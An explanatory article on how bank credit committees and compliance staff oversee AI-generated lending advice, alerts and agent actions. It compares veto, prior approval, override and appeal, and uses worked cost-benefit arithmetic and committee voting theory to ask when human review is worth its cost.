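# AI advice and committee vetoes in financial decisions

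## What does it mean for a committee to hold a veto over AI advice?

Banks decide on larger loans in credit committees, groups of senior staff with formal authority to approve, change or refuse lending above a set size or risk. Much of what these committees read now comes from software. AI advice is a score, recommendation, alert or drafted paper that an AI system produces for the people making a decision. A veto is the power to stop a recommended action but not to replace it with another. A committee with a veto over AI advice can refuse a loan that the system recommends. The bank's rules determine whether it can do more, and people often use "veto" for quite different powers. Staff who investigate money laundering or monitor trading hold similar powers over other kinds of machine output.

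### How committees came to work with models

Lending by committee is much older than statistics about borrowers. In 1941 the American economist David Durand compared instalment loans that had been repaid with loans that had gone bad, and showed that a few facts about an applicant helped to distinguish them. Fair, Isaac and Company, which Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded in 1956, turned this idea into a product called the scorecard. Each fact about the applicant earns points, and the lender compares the total with a cut-off. For companies, Edward Altman's Z-score of 1968 combined five financial ratios into a single score for predicting bankruptcy.

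Lenders came to use scorecards to decide many small consumer loans with hardly any human involvement. Company loans are fewer, larger and less alike, so committees mostly used the score as one piece of evidence among several. The Basel II capital rules of 2004 made this arrangement more formal. They let banks use their own risk ratings to calculate how much capital to hold, but required those banks to document how they combined staff judgement with model results.

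Scorecards are predictive models, which learn from past cases to estimate things such as a new borrower's chance of default. Generative models produce new text, such as a summary of a borrower's accounts. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions with limited human involvement. It might, for example, fetch the accounts, calculate the ratios, identify a missing document and draft the paper. One vendor's product may contain all three. According to Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), the legal risk depends on the type. Predictive models can drift or carry bias, generative models can produce false statements or text that can't be traced to its sources, and agents also raise the question of what they may do and when they must stop.

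The best independent count of AI adoption comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 81% were at least piloting AI. For credit risk and underwriting, the share was 54%, with 26% in full deployment and 28% still in pilots or development. For anti-money-laundering and customer identity checks, it was 52%. Adoption of AI agents was also 52%, though only 23% of firms had taken them past the pilot stage. Fewer traditional institutions (45%) than financial technology firms (57%) had adopted agents.

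These figures are probably too high. Firms volunteered for the survey and assessed themselves, and those keen on AI had more reason to answer. More than a third had about 50 employees or fewer, so the results may not represent large banks well. The figures also count firms rather than decisions, so a bank that scores one small product counts as much as a bank that scores everything. It is not known how many of these systems are subject to a human veto, although 55% of the firms named loss of human oversight among the main risks.

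### One company loan, from application to signature

Suppose a maker of packaging machines asks its bank for a $5 million revolving credit line, which it can draw on, repay and draw on again. The details vary between banks, but the order of events is fairly standard.

**Data gathering.** The company sends its accounts, forecasts and ownership papers, and software copies the figures into the bank's template, which bankers call spreading. An analyst can stop an error here by comparing the template with the accounts, which matters because every later step uses the same figures. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a regional bank's "AI Approver Assistant" for lending to smaller firms. The assistant extracted financial data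 with over 80% accuracy, so close to a fifth of the data could still have been wrong.

**Model score.** A predictive model turns the figures into a score, often an estimate of the chance that the company will default within a year. The bank may have a cut-off, and may also have a referral trigger, a preset rule that sends a case from automatic processing to human review. A small change in score can change the outcome for a case near the cut-off. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, found in an experiment on FICO credit data that a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the policy threshold. A banker can challenge the inputs at this stage. If the score is poor, the banker can also drop the request, and the committee then never hears of it.

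For the risk rating, the bank converts the score into a grade. The grade affects the interest rate, the collateral and how senior the decision-maker has to be under the bank's delegated authority (its written limits on who may decide alone). An analyst can argue for a worse grade after learning that the company's largest customer has just gone bankrupt, or for a better one after seeing a new long-term contract. Legal 500 says AI may also influence the covenants, the promises a borrower makes about such things as its level of debt. A committee may then be discussing terms that a model has largely set.

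A **credit paper**, or credit memo, is a request for approval of a loan amount. At DBS, Singapore's largest bank, the relationship managers who look after corporate clients used to spend most of their time and effort on these papers. DBS is now giving about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers a set of AI agents that perform more than 70 tasks and produce a first draft, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. The staff then question the agents, do further research and add what they know about the client.

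McKinsey's *The future is agentic* recommends building such systems in layers. Some agents read annual reports and calculate ratios, others check the work for gaps and breaches of policy, and a last group compiles the draft. A credit officer still validates the result and can send it back. Banks report large time savings. The lender with the Approver Assistant reports cutting the preparation of a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes, but faster preparation is little evidence that the loans were any better. A fluent draft may also encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without weighing other evidence.

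The committee members read the paper, question the banker and decide. They can approve the loan, refuse it or send the paper back. At most banks they can also approve the loan on different terms, which gives them more than a veto in the strict sense.

**Signature.** Lawyers draw up the contract and authorised officers sign it. The American lender Customers Bank plans to use AI for legal documents as well as credit papers, and hopes to close commercial loans in about seven days instead of the current 30 to 45, according to The Paypers' *Customers Bank signs multiyear AI deal with OpenAI*. An officer can still withhold a signature if the borrower has not met the conditions. Once the contract binds the bank, the bank can no longer refuse the loan and has only the remedies the contract gives it.

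After a loan is made, AI continues to advise by watching for signs of trouble. The Asian Banker reported that employees at the Chinese bank CMB adopted 68% of the findings from AI monitoring of existing loans. They set aside the rest, but we can't tell whether they were right to without knowing how those borrowers fared.

The committee comes near the end of this process and mostly sees the finished paper. If the software misread a debt figure on the first day, the score, the grade and the draft can all agree with one another and still be wrong. The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reported that Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, said human checks belong at numerous points along a chain of AI processes, not only at the end.

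Banks do not always know where those points are. Legal 500 describes a hypothetical bank that buys a tool for spreading accounts. The tool begins to flag covenant problems, then to draft parts of the memo, and eventually the risk ratings change with its output. By then the tool is part of the lending decision, but nobody has updated the credit policy.

### Veto, prior approval, override and appeal

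People discussing human control often confuse four powers. These powers differ in who holds them, what happens when the holder does nothing, and whether they can help an applicant the model turned down.

| Power | Who holds it | If the holder does nothing | Can it turn a refusal into a loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Committee or officer | The recommended action goes ahead | No |
| Prior approval | Committee or officer | The action waits | No |
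| Override | Staff with authority to depart from the model | The model's recommendation stands | Yes, if the rules allow overrides in that direction |
| Appeal | The customer | The decision stands | Yes, if the reviewer can change the outcome |

A committee vote on a loan is a form of prior approval, since the loan can't be made without it. The vote includes a veto, because members can say no, which is probably why people use "prior approval" and "veto" interchangeably. The two differ when reviewers are too busy or absent to respond. If a bank's system renews small credit lines every night unless an officer objects by six o'clock, the officer has a veto, but being off sick has the same effect as approving every renewal.

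Supervisors now favour prior approval for the riskier actions of AI agents. The Financial Stability Board's draft of June 2026 proposed human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above a certain threshold, according to TechCentral (2026). Its final guidance in October asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reported. In one of the Board's case studies, a large international bank already requires such approval. Its agent looks for new fraud patterns and writes rules to detect them, and the bank's fraud team reviews and approves every new rule before it takes effect.

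An override is any human decision that departs from the model's recommendation. When staff veto a loan that the model would approve, lenders call it a high-side override because the score is above the cut-off. When staff approve a loan that the model would refuse, it is a low-side override. A bank can permit one and forbid the other, so the claim that "staff can override the model" is incomplete without specifying which kind is allowed.

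A customer can appeal only after the decision has been made. From January 2027, a Colorado law will give individuals a limited right to human review when automated technology influences a consequential decision about them, including a lending decision. The packaging company could not use this right for its own loan, but Legal 500 notes that such a law may matter where the process involves an individual owner or guarantor. An appeal also depends on the customer knowing that something went wrong, and a customer told only that the loan was declined has little basis for an appeal.

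### Why a veto cannot rescue a refused applicant

The table's first row has a consequence that is easy to prove. Let *M* be 1 if the model recommends a loan and 0 if it recommends refusal, and let *V* be 1 if the committee vetoes and 0 if it does not. The bank lends only when

*M* × (1 − *V*) = 1.

If *M* is 0, the product is 0 whatever the committee does. A veto can therefore only remove loans from the set that the model recommends.

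In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loan applicants, a model recommends 700, of whom 40 would fail to repay, and refuses 300, of whom 60 would have repaid in full. A committee with perfect judgement and a veto over approvals would stop all 40 bad loans, but it could not approve the 60 good applicants the model refused, so 60 of the model's 100 mistakes would remain.

The committee's catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers stop, is 100% among the cases that reached the committee but 40% among all the model's mistakes. Anyone who quotes a committee's catch rate needs to say which mistakes they counted.

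Real committees also stop some good loans. The false veto rate is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly stop. If the committee vetoes 5% of the 660 sound approvals, it refuses another 33 creditworthy applicants, and the total wrongly refused rises from 60 to 93. The veto has made the bank safer but wrongful refusals more common. The bank may not notice these mistakes, because a bad loan shows up in its accounts but a refused applicant leaves no repayment record with it. To correct wrongful refusals, a bank has to show some of the model's refusals to people who can reverse them.

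### Alerts, sanctions matches and limits

Compliance departments face the same asymmetry. A model scans payments and raises an alert when it finds signs of money laundering. An analyst investigates and either closes the alert or escalates it, which may lead the bank to file a report with the authorities. Closing an alert works like a veto, because it stops the action that the model's output would otherwise lead to. But the analyst cannot correct the model when it misses a suspicious payment, because there is no alert to review. Better judgement about alerts would not catch these payments, so someone has to check payments that the model passed.

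The roles change in sanctions screening, where the machine advises stopping. Screening software compares the names in a payment with official lists of people and organisations that the bank may not deal with, and holds the payment when a name looks close enough. An analyst who finds that the customer merely shares a name with someone on the list overrides that advice and releases the payment. A wrong release can break the law, whereas a wrong hold mostly delays an innocent customer. A reviewer who could only veto would be unable to help that customer, because the payment is already on hold.

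A risk committee can refuse trades in advance by setting trading or exposure limits. It decides how much the bank may stand to lose on one borrower, market or trading desk, and software blocks or flags any order that would exceed that limit. The committee does not see the individual trades. A trader who wants to exceed the limit has to ask for a temporary increase, which is a case of prior approval.

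The scope of each of these powers depends on what the bank lets the system do alone. Han distinguishes four levels. In trading, a system that assists retrieves market data, one that recommends proposes trades, one that acts with approval submits orders that a person has approved, and one that acts autonomously executes trades and adapts by itself. A reviewer can refuse a proposal at the second level and withhold approval at the third. At the fourth, people have to set limits beforehand or interrupt the system while it is running. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board found little evidence of generative AI in fully autonomous trading, though firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare trade instructions.

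## Why should people keep the power to refuse?

A committee takes time and money, and it refuses some good loans as well as bad ones. If a model predicts default at least as well as the people who review its advice, the bank needs a reason to keep paying for the review. Defenders of the veto cite bankers' knowledge, how models perform in a crisis, responsibility, fairness to the customer, and the danger of every lender relying on similar software. These arguments are independent of each other, and some are much better than others.

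### Knowledge that never reaches the model

A committee with a veto can act on soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put into data fields. Suppose the model scores the packaging company well and the committee is about to approve its $5 million credit line. One member learned over lunch last week that the company's finance director is about to resign over a quarrel about how the firm books its sales. The accounts don't show this, but the committee can refuse the loan that afternoon. For mortgages, the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives more ordinary examples, such as the borrower's job security and upcoming expenses.

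A model can use only recorded information, and sometimes the decisive fact was never recorded. It is less clear that knowing such facts helps people make better predictions. Psychologists have tested this for about a century and have mostly found that statistical methods predict better than people do.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a typical test from 1943, in which college counsellors and a formula each predicted the grades of new students. The formula used only the student's school record and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had both of these, plus further test results, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. The counsellors were about as accurate as the formula for women and less accurate for men.

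Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, collected about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book. After other researchers corrected an error in the one study he had counted for the experts, the statistical method matched or beat the experts in all of them. By 1996 Grove had gathered 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis and parole violations to the bankruptcy of firms. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8. A clear difference meant one about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their experience made little or no difference. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) published the full analysis in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and put the average advantage of mechanical methods at about 10%.

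Even if a committee does as well as a formula, the tie counts against the committee, because formulas are cheaper to use. Meehl calculated that a case conference at the US Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

Many bankers would reply that they use both the score and their judgement. Grove and Meehl had often heard this reply, and answered that the two methods compete whenever they disagree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to admit the applicant or not. A veto gives the committee the final say when it wants to refuse, so the bank needs to know whether the score or the committee is usually right in those disagreements.

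Soft information can also be turned into numbers. A bank can ask the relationship manager to rate the company's management from one to five, and let the model weigh the rating with everything else. A 1941 scale built this way from psychiatrists' impressions, some of them very vague, predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, while the psychiatrists' own forecasts correctly predicted 52%. On this evidence, people are worth employing to gather information, but a formula should often combine it.

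Meehl's own 1954 book contains the best reply. In its example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would disregard the prediction, because broken legs are too rare for a statistician to have included them in the formula. The finance director's quarrel is also rare, specific and obviously relevant.

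But people who look for broken legs tend to find too many. If experts could reliably tell the real ones from the false, their extra information should have helped them beat the formulas in more than 8 of 136 studies. The argument therefore supports a veto that members rarely use and that rests on a fact they can name. It gives little support to a veto based on general unease about a borrower. However, few of these studies concerned lending, and they compared experts with formulas rather than testing a committee that reads the formula's result before it decides. Lenders' records of overrides, which a later section covers, are more direct evidence.

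### When the past stops being a guide

A credit model learns from old loans, so it works as long as new borrowers with the same recorded facts behave as the old ones did. That stopped being true during the American subprime mortgage boom. The economists Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig examined subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006, when lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors. The investors looked mainly at recorded facts such as the credit score, so lenders had less reason to find out anything else. Over time, borrowers with the same recorded facts became riskier. A model fitted to the early loans therefore predicted too few defaults among the later ones, especially for borrowers about whom soft (unrecorded) information mattered most.

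This is a good example of a model failing, but it is weak evidence for relying on human judgement. The lenders employed plenty of people who could have refused those mortgages, but the incentives that spoiled the data also stopped those people from checking.

People can react faster than a model when a change is sudden and visible. A model cannot learn from defaults that haven't happened yet, and a loan may take a year or more to go bad. In March 2020 any banker in Milan could see that the restaurants were shut, while a model trained on 2019 data still used last year's takings to predict next year's.

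In *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) studied lending to Italian companies in 2019 and 2020, using data on 124 banks and 170,645 firms. Only 9 of the banks used AI to help assess borrowers at the start and 14 at the end, but these were large banks, with €455 billion of the loans in December 2019 against €750 billion for all the others. The economists kept only firms that borrowed from at least two banks, so that they could compare what different banks offered the same firm in the same quarter. This removes most of the effect of some firms wanting more credit than others.

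Before the pandemic, long-standing clients got fairly poor terms. A bank that knows a firm well can charge it more, because rival banks know less about the firm and hesitate to bid for its business. Economists call this rent extraction, and the banks with AI did less of it. For a relationship of the same length, they charged lower rates on term loans, and their credit to the firm grew at least 1.2% more.

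In 2020 the banks without AI increased term lending to long-standing clients by 1.36% and cut the interest rate by 0.09 percentage points. The banks with AI made no significant change in either, so they no longer offered better terms than the other banks, as they had before the crisis. The effect also appeared in firms' total borrowing. Firms with a markedly longer relationship with their main bank had 5% more term loans in the crisis, but only 2% more if that bank used AI and supplied half of the firm's credit.

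Gambacorta and colleagues measured the amount and price of credit. They did not measure whether the AI predicted defaults correctly or record who could overrule it, so their results do not prove that the models failed. The banks with AI seem to have responded more to each firm's own condition and less to the economy, which a bank's shareholders might well prefer.

The Covid result is also an odd argument for a veto in particular. A veto can protect the bank from lending on out-of-date predictions, but existing clients needed more credit in 2020. To support them, a bank needed staff with the authority to override rejections based on the score.

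### Somebody has to answer for the loan

If the packaging company fails owing $5 million, the bank's board and its supervisors will want to know why the bank lent the money. They can't question a scorecard about its judgement, and getting rid of it wouldn't teach anyone to lend more carefully. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996 how computers weaken what she called answerability. Many people contribute to a system, so none of them seems responsible. People also treat bugs as normal and blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. A committee with the power to refuse partly restores answerability, because its members chose whether to approve the loan and put their names to the decision.

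*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how this solution can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

One of the cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full and misled them. They shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline.

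After an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, the blame fell on the pilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, the failure counts as the pilot's alone, even though decades of research had shown that people are bad at sudden handovers.

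People do not always blame the person nearest to a failure. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public largely blamed the machine and its maker. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before the press reported it.

None of these cases involves a bank, and Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability. But a committee that approves a loan because of a misread debt figure is in much the same position as the operators with the misleading tank. Its members are at least senior enough to demand better papers. A junior analyst who closes hundreds of money-laundering alerts a week has far less control over the system, and is probably more likely to become the crumple zone.

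People should still be held responsible, but for what they control. The committee can answer for lending on the evidence in front of it, and the executives who bought the software and set the cut-off should answer for the quality of that evidence. Vernon De Mars, a researcher at the Robert Schuman Centre for Advanced Studies, thinks finance is moving the other way when it uses AI against crime, towards oversight that looks like control but leaves it unclear who is accountable.

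### A customer who wants to argue back

A refusal can mean that someone loses a house or a business, so many people feel that the applicant is owed a reason and a person who can reconsider. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) presented each of 777 people in the United States with one of four situations, involving medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. In three of the four, participants significantly preferred a human decision to an automated one. They valued human judgement and the ability to consider things that numbers leave out. However, the mortgage question concerned a high or low interest rate rather than a refusal, and a preference for human decisions does not make those decisions better.

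A defender of statistics can also argue that an applicant's uniqueness is no reason to prefer a banker's hunch to a good estimate. Applicants often object that they are individuals and not averages, but nobody would accept that reasoning from a physician. Grove and Meehl ask their readers to imagine a patient who wants to know how often an operation works, and a physician who replies that percentages don't matter because the patient is unique.

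But many of the objections refused customers raise are about errors in their files, not the model's forecasting. The missed payments may belong to someone else with the same name, or the income figure may leave out a second job. A reviewer only has to check the fact, correct the file and run the same model again, so even one who forecasts worse than the model can fix the mistake.

For this purpose the customer needs an appeal rather than a committee with a veto. A veto may even be the hardest kind of refusal to contest. If the committee turns down the packaging company because of what a member heard at lunch, the company may never learn of the rumour and so can't show that it is false. Using soft information in this way can conflict with the duty to give reasons. A bank that wants to do both has to make its committee write down the actual reason for each veto, in a form it would be willing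 to show the borrower. A later section covers what the law requires a lender to disclose.

### Every lender making the same mistake

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse the same creditworthy applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model and data, the chance is 1 in 10, and the applicants wrongly refused can't borrow from any of the five.

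Shared mistakes also matter when the model is too generous. If it underrates the risk of lending on office buildings, all five banks will hold too many such loans and lose money on them at the same time. That is more dangerous for the financial system than the same losses spread over many years.

Human vetoes might help by making the banks less alike. Suppose each committee stops 30% of the bad office loans. If all five committees see similar bad loans and judge them independently, the chance that they all approve is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Without the committees, it would be 100%.

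The 17% chance that all five committees approve assumes that they decide independently. But bankers read the same news, compete for the same clients and tend to become optimistic at the same time, as the subprime years showed. If all five committees have the same blind spots, the chance rises to 70%. Lenders could also get some variety more cheaply by using different models or different data. And a committee that sees only approvals can't help a good applicant whom five copies of one model have refused.

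The extent of this danger today is uncertain. In the Cambridge survey, 54% of firms were using or piloting AI for credit risk, but they may not have been using the same AI. The argument is a stronger reason for supervisors to find out how similar lenders' models are than for any one bank to keep a committee.

### A check that people may be unable to perform

The most damaging criticism of the veto is that it can make a bank careless about the model. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and found two faults. The evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies expect. The promise of oversight also makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors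 shift the blame for harm onto frontline staff. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

This could happen in a bank with the earlier pool of applicants, where the model recommended 700 loans, of which 40 would go bad. Suppose the bank would never let a worse model lend by itself, but accepts a cheaper one with 80 bad loans among its 700 because a committee will review every loan. If the committee catches 30% of the bad loans, 56 get through. Even if every veto is correct, the bank ends up with more bad loans than the 40 it would have had with the better model and no committee.

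Unlike a government agency, a bank loses its own money on a bad loan, so it has a strong reason to find out whether its reviewers catch bad loans. It has much less reason to look for good applicants it wrongly refused, and in that respect it is fairly similar to an agency that wrongly denies a benefit.

Green does not argue for leaving everything to the algorithm. Green proposes that an institution justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. A bank has no equivalent of that public approval, but it could adopt the rest. When deciding whether to approve a model, it would assume that nobody will catch the model's errors, and credit the committee only with a catch rate the bank has measured.

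### If the reviewers are no better than the model

Three of the arguments for a veto depend on reviewers being accurate. Soft information is useful only if reviewers can tell a decisive fact the AI missed from a bad feeling. Judgement in a crisis is useful only if they notice the change and draw the right conclusion from it. Vetoes protect against lenders erring together only if they stop bad loans more often than sound ones, since random vetoes would leave the remaining loans no safer on average. All three arguments therefore rest on evidence about catch rates and false veto rates, and a bank with poor figures should stop relying on them.

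Answerability and contestability are reasons to keep the power to refuse even if the reviewers predict no better than the model, or somewhat worse. A board can still question a person who had a real choice, and a customer can still get a false entry corrected. But the person who answers for a loan needs the time, information and authority to refuse it. A veto only lets a reviewer block a loan, so a bank that takes contestability seriously also has to give the person who hears a customer's complaint the power to reverse a refusal.

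## When does a veto save more than it costs?

Whether a catch rate is good enough depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Vetoing a bad loan saves the bank a large loss, while vetoing a good one forfeits a modest profit. But most of the loans a decent model recommends are good, so reviewers have far more chances to forfeit a profit than to prevent a loss. A short formula shows whether the losses avoided exceed the profits forfeited.

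### What one review is worth

Let *p* be the share of recommended loans that are bad, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false veto rate. The bank loses *L* on a bad loan, earns *g* on a good one and pays *c* for each review. Without a veto, it would make every loan that the AI recommends. With a veto, there is a chance *p* × *d* that the next loan is bad and the reviewers stop it, which saves *L*. There is also a chance (1 − *p*) × *f* that the loan is good and they stop it anyway, which forgoes *g*. The value of the veto per recommended loan is therefore

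*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *g* − *c*.

Before the cost of review, this is positive only if

*d* / *f* > (1 − *p*) × *g* / (*p* × *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. Reviewers must be at least that many times as likely to stop a bad loan as a good one.

In an invented example, an AI system recommends 1,000 small-business loans, of which 3% are bad. A bad loan loses $45,000 and a good one earns $3,000. The reviewers catch 40% of the bad loans and wrongly veto 5% of the good ones. On average, they stop 12 of the 30 bad loans, saving $540,000, and 48.5 of the 970 good ones, forgoing $145,500. The net gain is $394,500, so the veto saves more than it costs if reviewing each loan costs less than about $394.

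Now suppose the reviewers rely on the AI's paper, so they mostly see the information the AI used, and their catch rate drops to 10%. They still veto 5% of the good loans because something in the paper bothers them. They save $135,000 and forgo $145,500, leaving the bank $10,500 worse off before paying for the reviews. To break even, their catch rate must be 2.16 times the rate at which they veto good loans. It was 8 times that rate when they caught 40%, but is now only twice that rate.

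A better model makes it harder for vetoes to save money. If only 1% of the recommended loans are bad, the break-even ratio rises to 6.6. Reviewers with a ratio of 8 still exceed it, but the gain shrinks to $31,500, or about $31 a loan, which is unlikely to cover the cost of the review. A bank that improves its model should therefore expect to review fewer loans, unless it has another reason to review them all.

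The same test can use the vetoed loans alone. A set of vetoes pays for itself, before review costs, if the share of those loans that would have gone bad is more than *g* / (*g* + *L*), which here is 3/48, or 6.25%. That share was about 20% for the better reviewers (12 of 60.5 vetoes) and just under 6% for those who relied on the AI's paper (3 of 51.5). It would be 3% if loans were vetoed at random. This version is easier to explain to a committee, but a bank can't observe the share directly because it never makes the vetoed loans.

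Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, made a rough estimate of this kind for a large European bank where riskier mortgage applications needed a risk manager's approval. Berg's figures imply that 10% to 15% of the refused loans would have defaulted within two years, depending on whether the risk managers turned away a third of the applications or a fifth. The bank earned a margin of about 1% a year and expected to recover 69% of a loan in default. At those rates, the vetoes would break even over two years if about 6% (2 in 33) of the refused loans would have defaulted. The vetoes therefore probably saved the bank more than they cost, as Berg concluded, although they applied to loan officers' proposals rather than to AI advice.

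### How many members should it take?

A committee also needs a voting rule. Suppose five members review each of the 1,000 loans, each member objects to 40% of the bad loans and 5% of the good ones, and their errors are independent.

| Objections needed for a veto | Bad loans stopped | Good loans stopped | Gain before review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 22.6% | $587,000 |
| Two | 66% | 2.3% | $829,000 |
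| Three (a majority) | 32% | 0.1% | $425,000 |

Giving every member a veto catches nearly all the bad loans but refuses more than a fifth of the good ones. Majority voting rarely refuses a good loan, but it lets most of the bad ones through and does little better than one reviewer working alone.

The loans on which the rules disagree show why requiring two objections for a veto works best. About 198 good loans and 8 bad ones draw exactly one objection. If the bank makes them all, the good loans earn $593,000 and the bad ones lose $350,000, so it should lend. About 21 good loans and 10 bad ones draw exactly two objections. The good loans in this group would earn $62,000 and the bad ones would lose $467,000, so the bank should refuse them all.

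The committee needs 5,000 individual reviews instead of 1,000. With the best rule, it gains about $435,000 more than a single reviewer, or about $109 for each of the 4,000 extra reviews. On loans this small, that is worth a senior banker's time only if each review is quick. The extra reviews are easier to justify on larger loans, which is a good reason to keep committees for those.

Most of the committee's advantage comes from the assumption of independence. If the members share all their errors, they vote the same way on every loan, so the number of objections a veto requires makes no difference and every rule gains the same $394,500 as a single reviewer. Real committees are somewhere between full independence and fully shared errors. If five members judge independently on half the loans and follow one another on the rest, the two-objection rule gains about $612,000.

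A shared AI paper may both lower each member's catch rate and make the members miss the same loans. With a catch rate of 10%, the two-objection rule would still gain about $44,000 if errors were independent, but it would lose $10,500 if they were fully shared. Five members who have read the same misleading paper are likely to end up nearer the loss.

### Sah and Stiglitz on fallible organisations

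The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out this trade-off in general form in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and Sah and Stiglitz studied how an organisation's structure combines those errors. They compared two extremes. In a hierarchy, a project goes to a higher bureau only if the lower one approves it, and both must approve. In a polyarchy, such as a market with two independent firms, a project that one firm rejects can still go to the other, so one approval is enough.

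If each reviewer approves a project with probability *a*, the hierarchy accepts it with probability *a*² and the polyarchy with probability *a*(2 − *a*). The difference, 2*a*(1 − *a*), is the chance that one reviewer approves and the other rejects. So the choice between the two structures depends only on whether projects with split reviews are worth accepting.

With two reviewers in the loan example, about 92 good loans and 14 bad ones would get one approval and one objection. Making those loans would earn $276,000 on the good ones and lose $648,000 on the bad ones, so each reviewer should be able to veto alone. In a committee of five, a lone objection is weaker evidence that a loan is bad, because the other four reviewers have approved it.

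*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees of any size. Its condition for the best voting rule is easiest to follow as a calculation with odds. A member approves 95% of good loans and 60% of bad ones, so each approval multiplies the odds that a loan is good by 95/60, or 1.58. Each objection divides those odds by 40/5, or eight. One objection therefore outweighs four approvals, which together multiply the odds by only about 6.3 (1.58⁴).

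The bank should lend if the product of these factors is at least 0.46, which is 1 divided by the break-even ratio. Four approvals and one objection give a product of 0.79, so the bank lends. Three approvals and two objections give 0.06, so it refuses. The bank can lend despite one objection because recommended loans are already such good prospects.

Two of their general results matter for a bank that changes its model or its committee.

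- When the projects are worse on average, the committee should require more approvals, and when they are better, fewer. In the loan example, if the share of bad recommendations falls to 1%, a veto for every member goes from a gain of $587,000 to a loss of $257,000. The two-objection rule still gains $231,000.
- A larger committee should require more approvals, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. A bank that expands its committee from five to nine and lets each member keep a veto would refuse 37% of its good loans, and its gain would fall to $260,000.

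Sah and Stiglitz put the cost of evaluation at the centre of the theory, because an organisation that could review projects for free could make its errors as rare as it liked. A hierarchy saves reviews because rejected projects go no further, but the saving is small when reviewers approve nearly everything. In the example, five levels in sequence would need an average of 4.5 reviews per loan, compared with 5 for a committee, and the borrower would probably wait longer for an answer.

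Their theory is limited here because it assumes that committee members communicate only a yes or a no. In a real meeting, a member who knows that the finance director is about to resign can say so, and that one objection can change four other votes for a good reason. But discussion can also spread a mistake.

The 1988 theory also mostly treats each member's accuracy as fixed, whatever the others do. An earlier working paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1985), instead lets reviewers choose how strict to be. Reviewers in a hierarchy are then less strict than those in a polyarchy, because they know somebody else will check or has already checked. A bank that adds a second approval therefore can't assume that the first reviewer will stay as strict.

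### Sending people only the cases worth their time

A bank can also choose which loans its reviewers see. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 recommended loans lie close to the model's cut-off and 10% of them are bad, compared with 1.25% of the other 800. With the original catch rate of 40%, the veto gains $333,000 on the 200 riskier loans and $61,500 on the rest, before review costs. If each review costs $150, the net gain is $244,500 from reviewing all the loans and $303,000 from reviewing only the riskier ones. The safer loans are worth reviewing only if a review costs less than about $77.

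Computer scientists have developed algorithms to make this choice case by case. In rejection learning, an older method, the model hands over the cases it is unsure about to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected in *Predict Responsibly* that this ignores how reliable that person is, and proposed "learning to defer". Their algorithm minimises the sum of the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it hands over. The two methods are equivalent only if the person is equally reliable on every case. In one of their examples, a model is unsure about melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse at recognising them, so the model should decide those cases itself.

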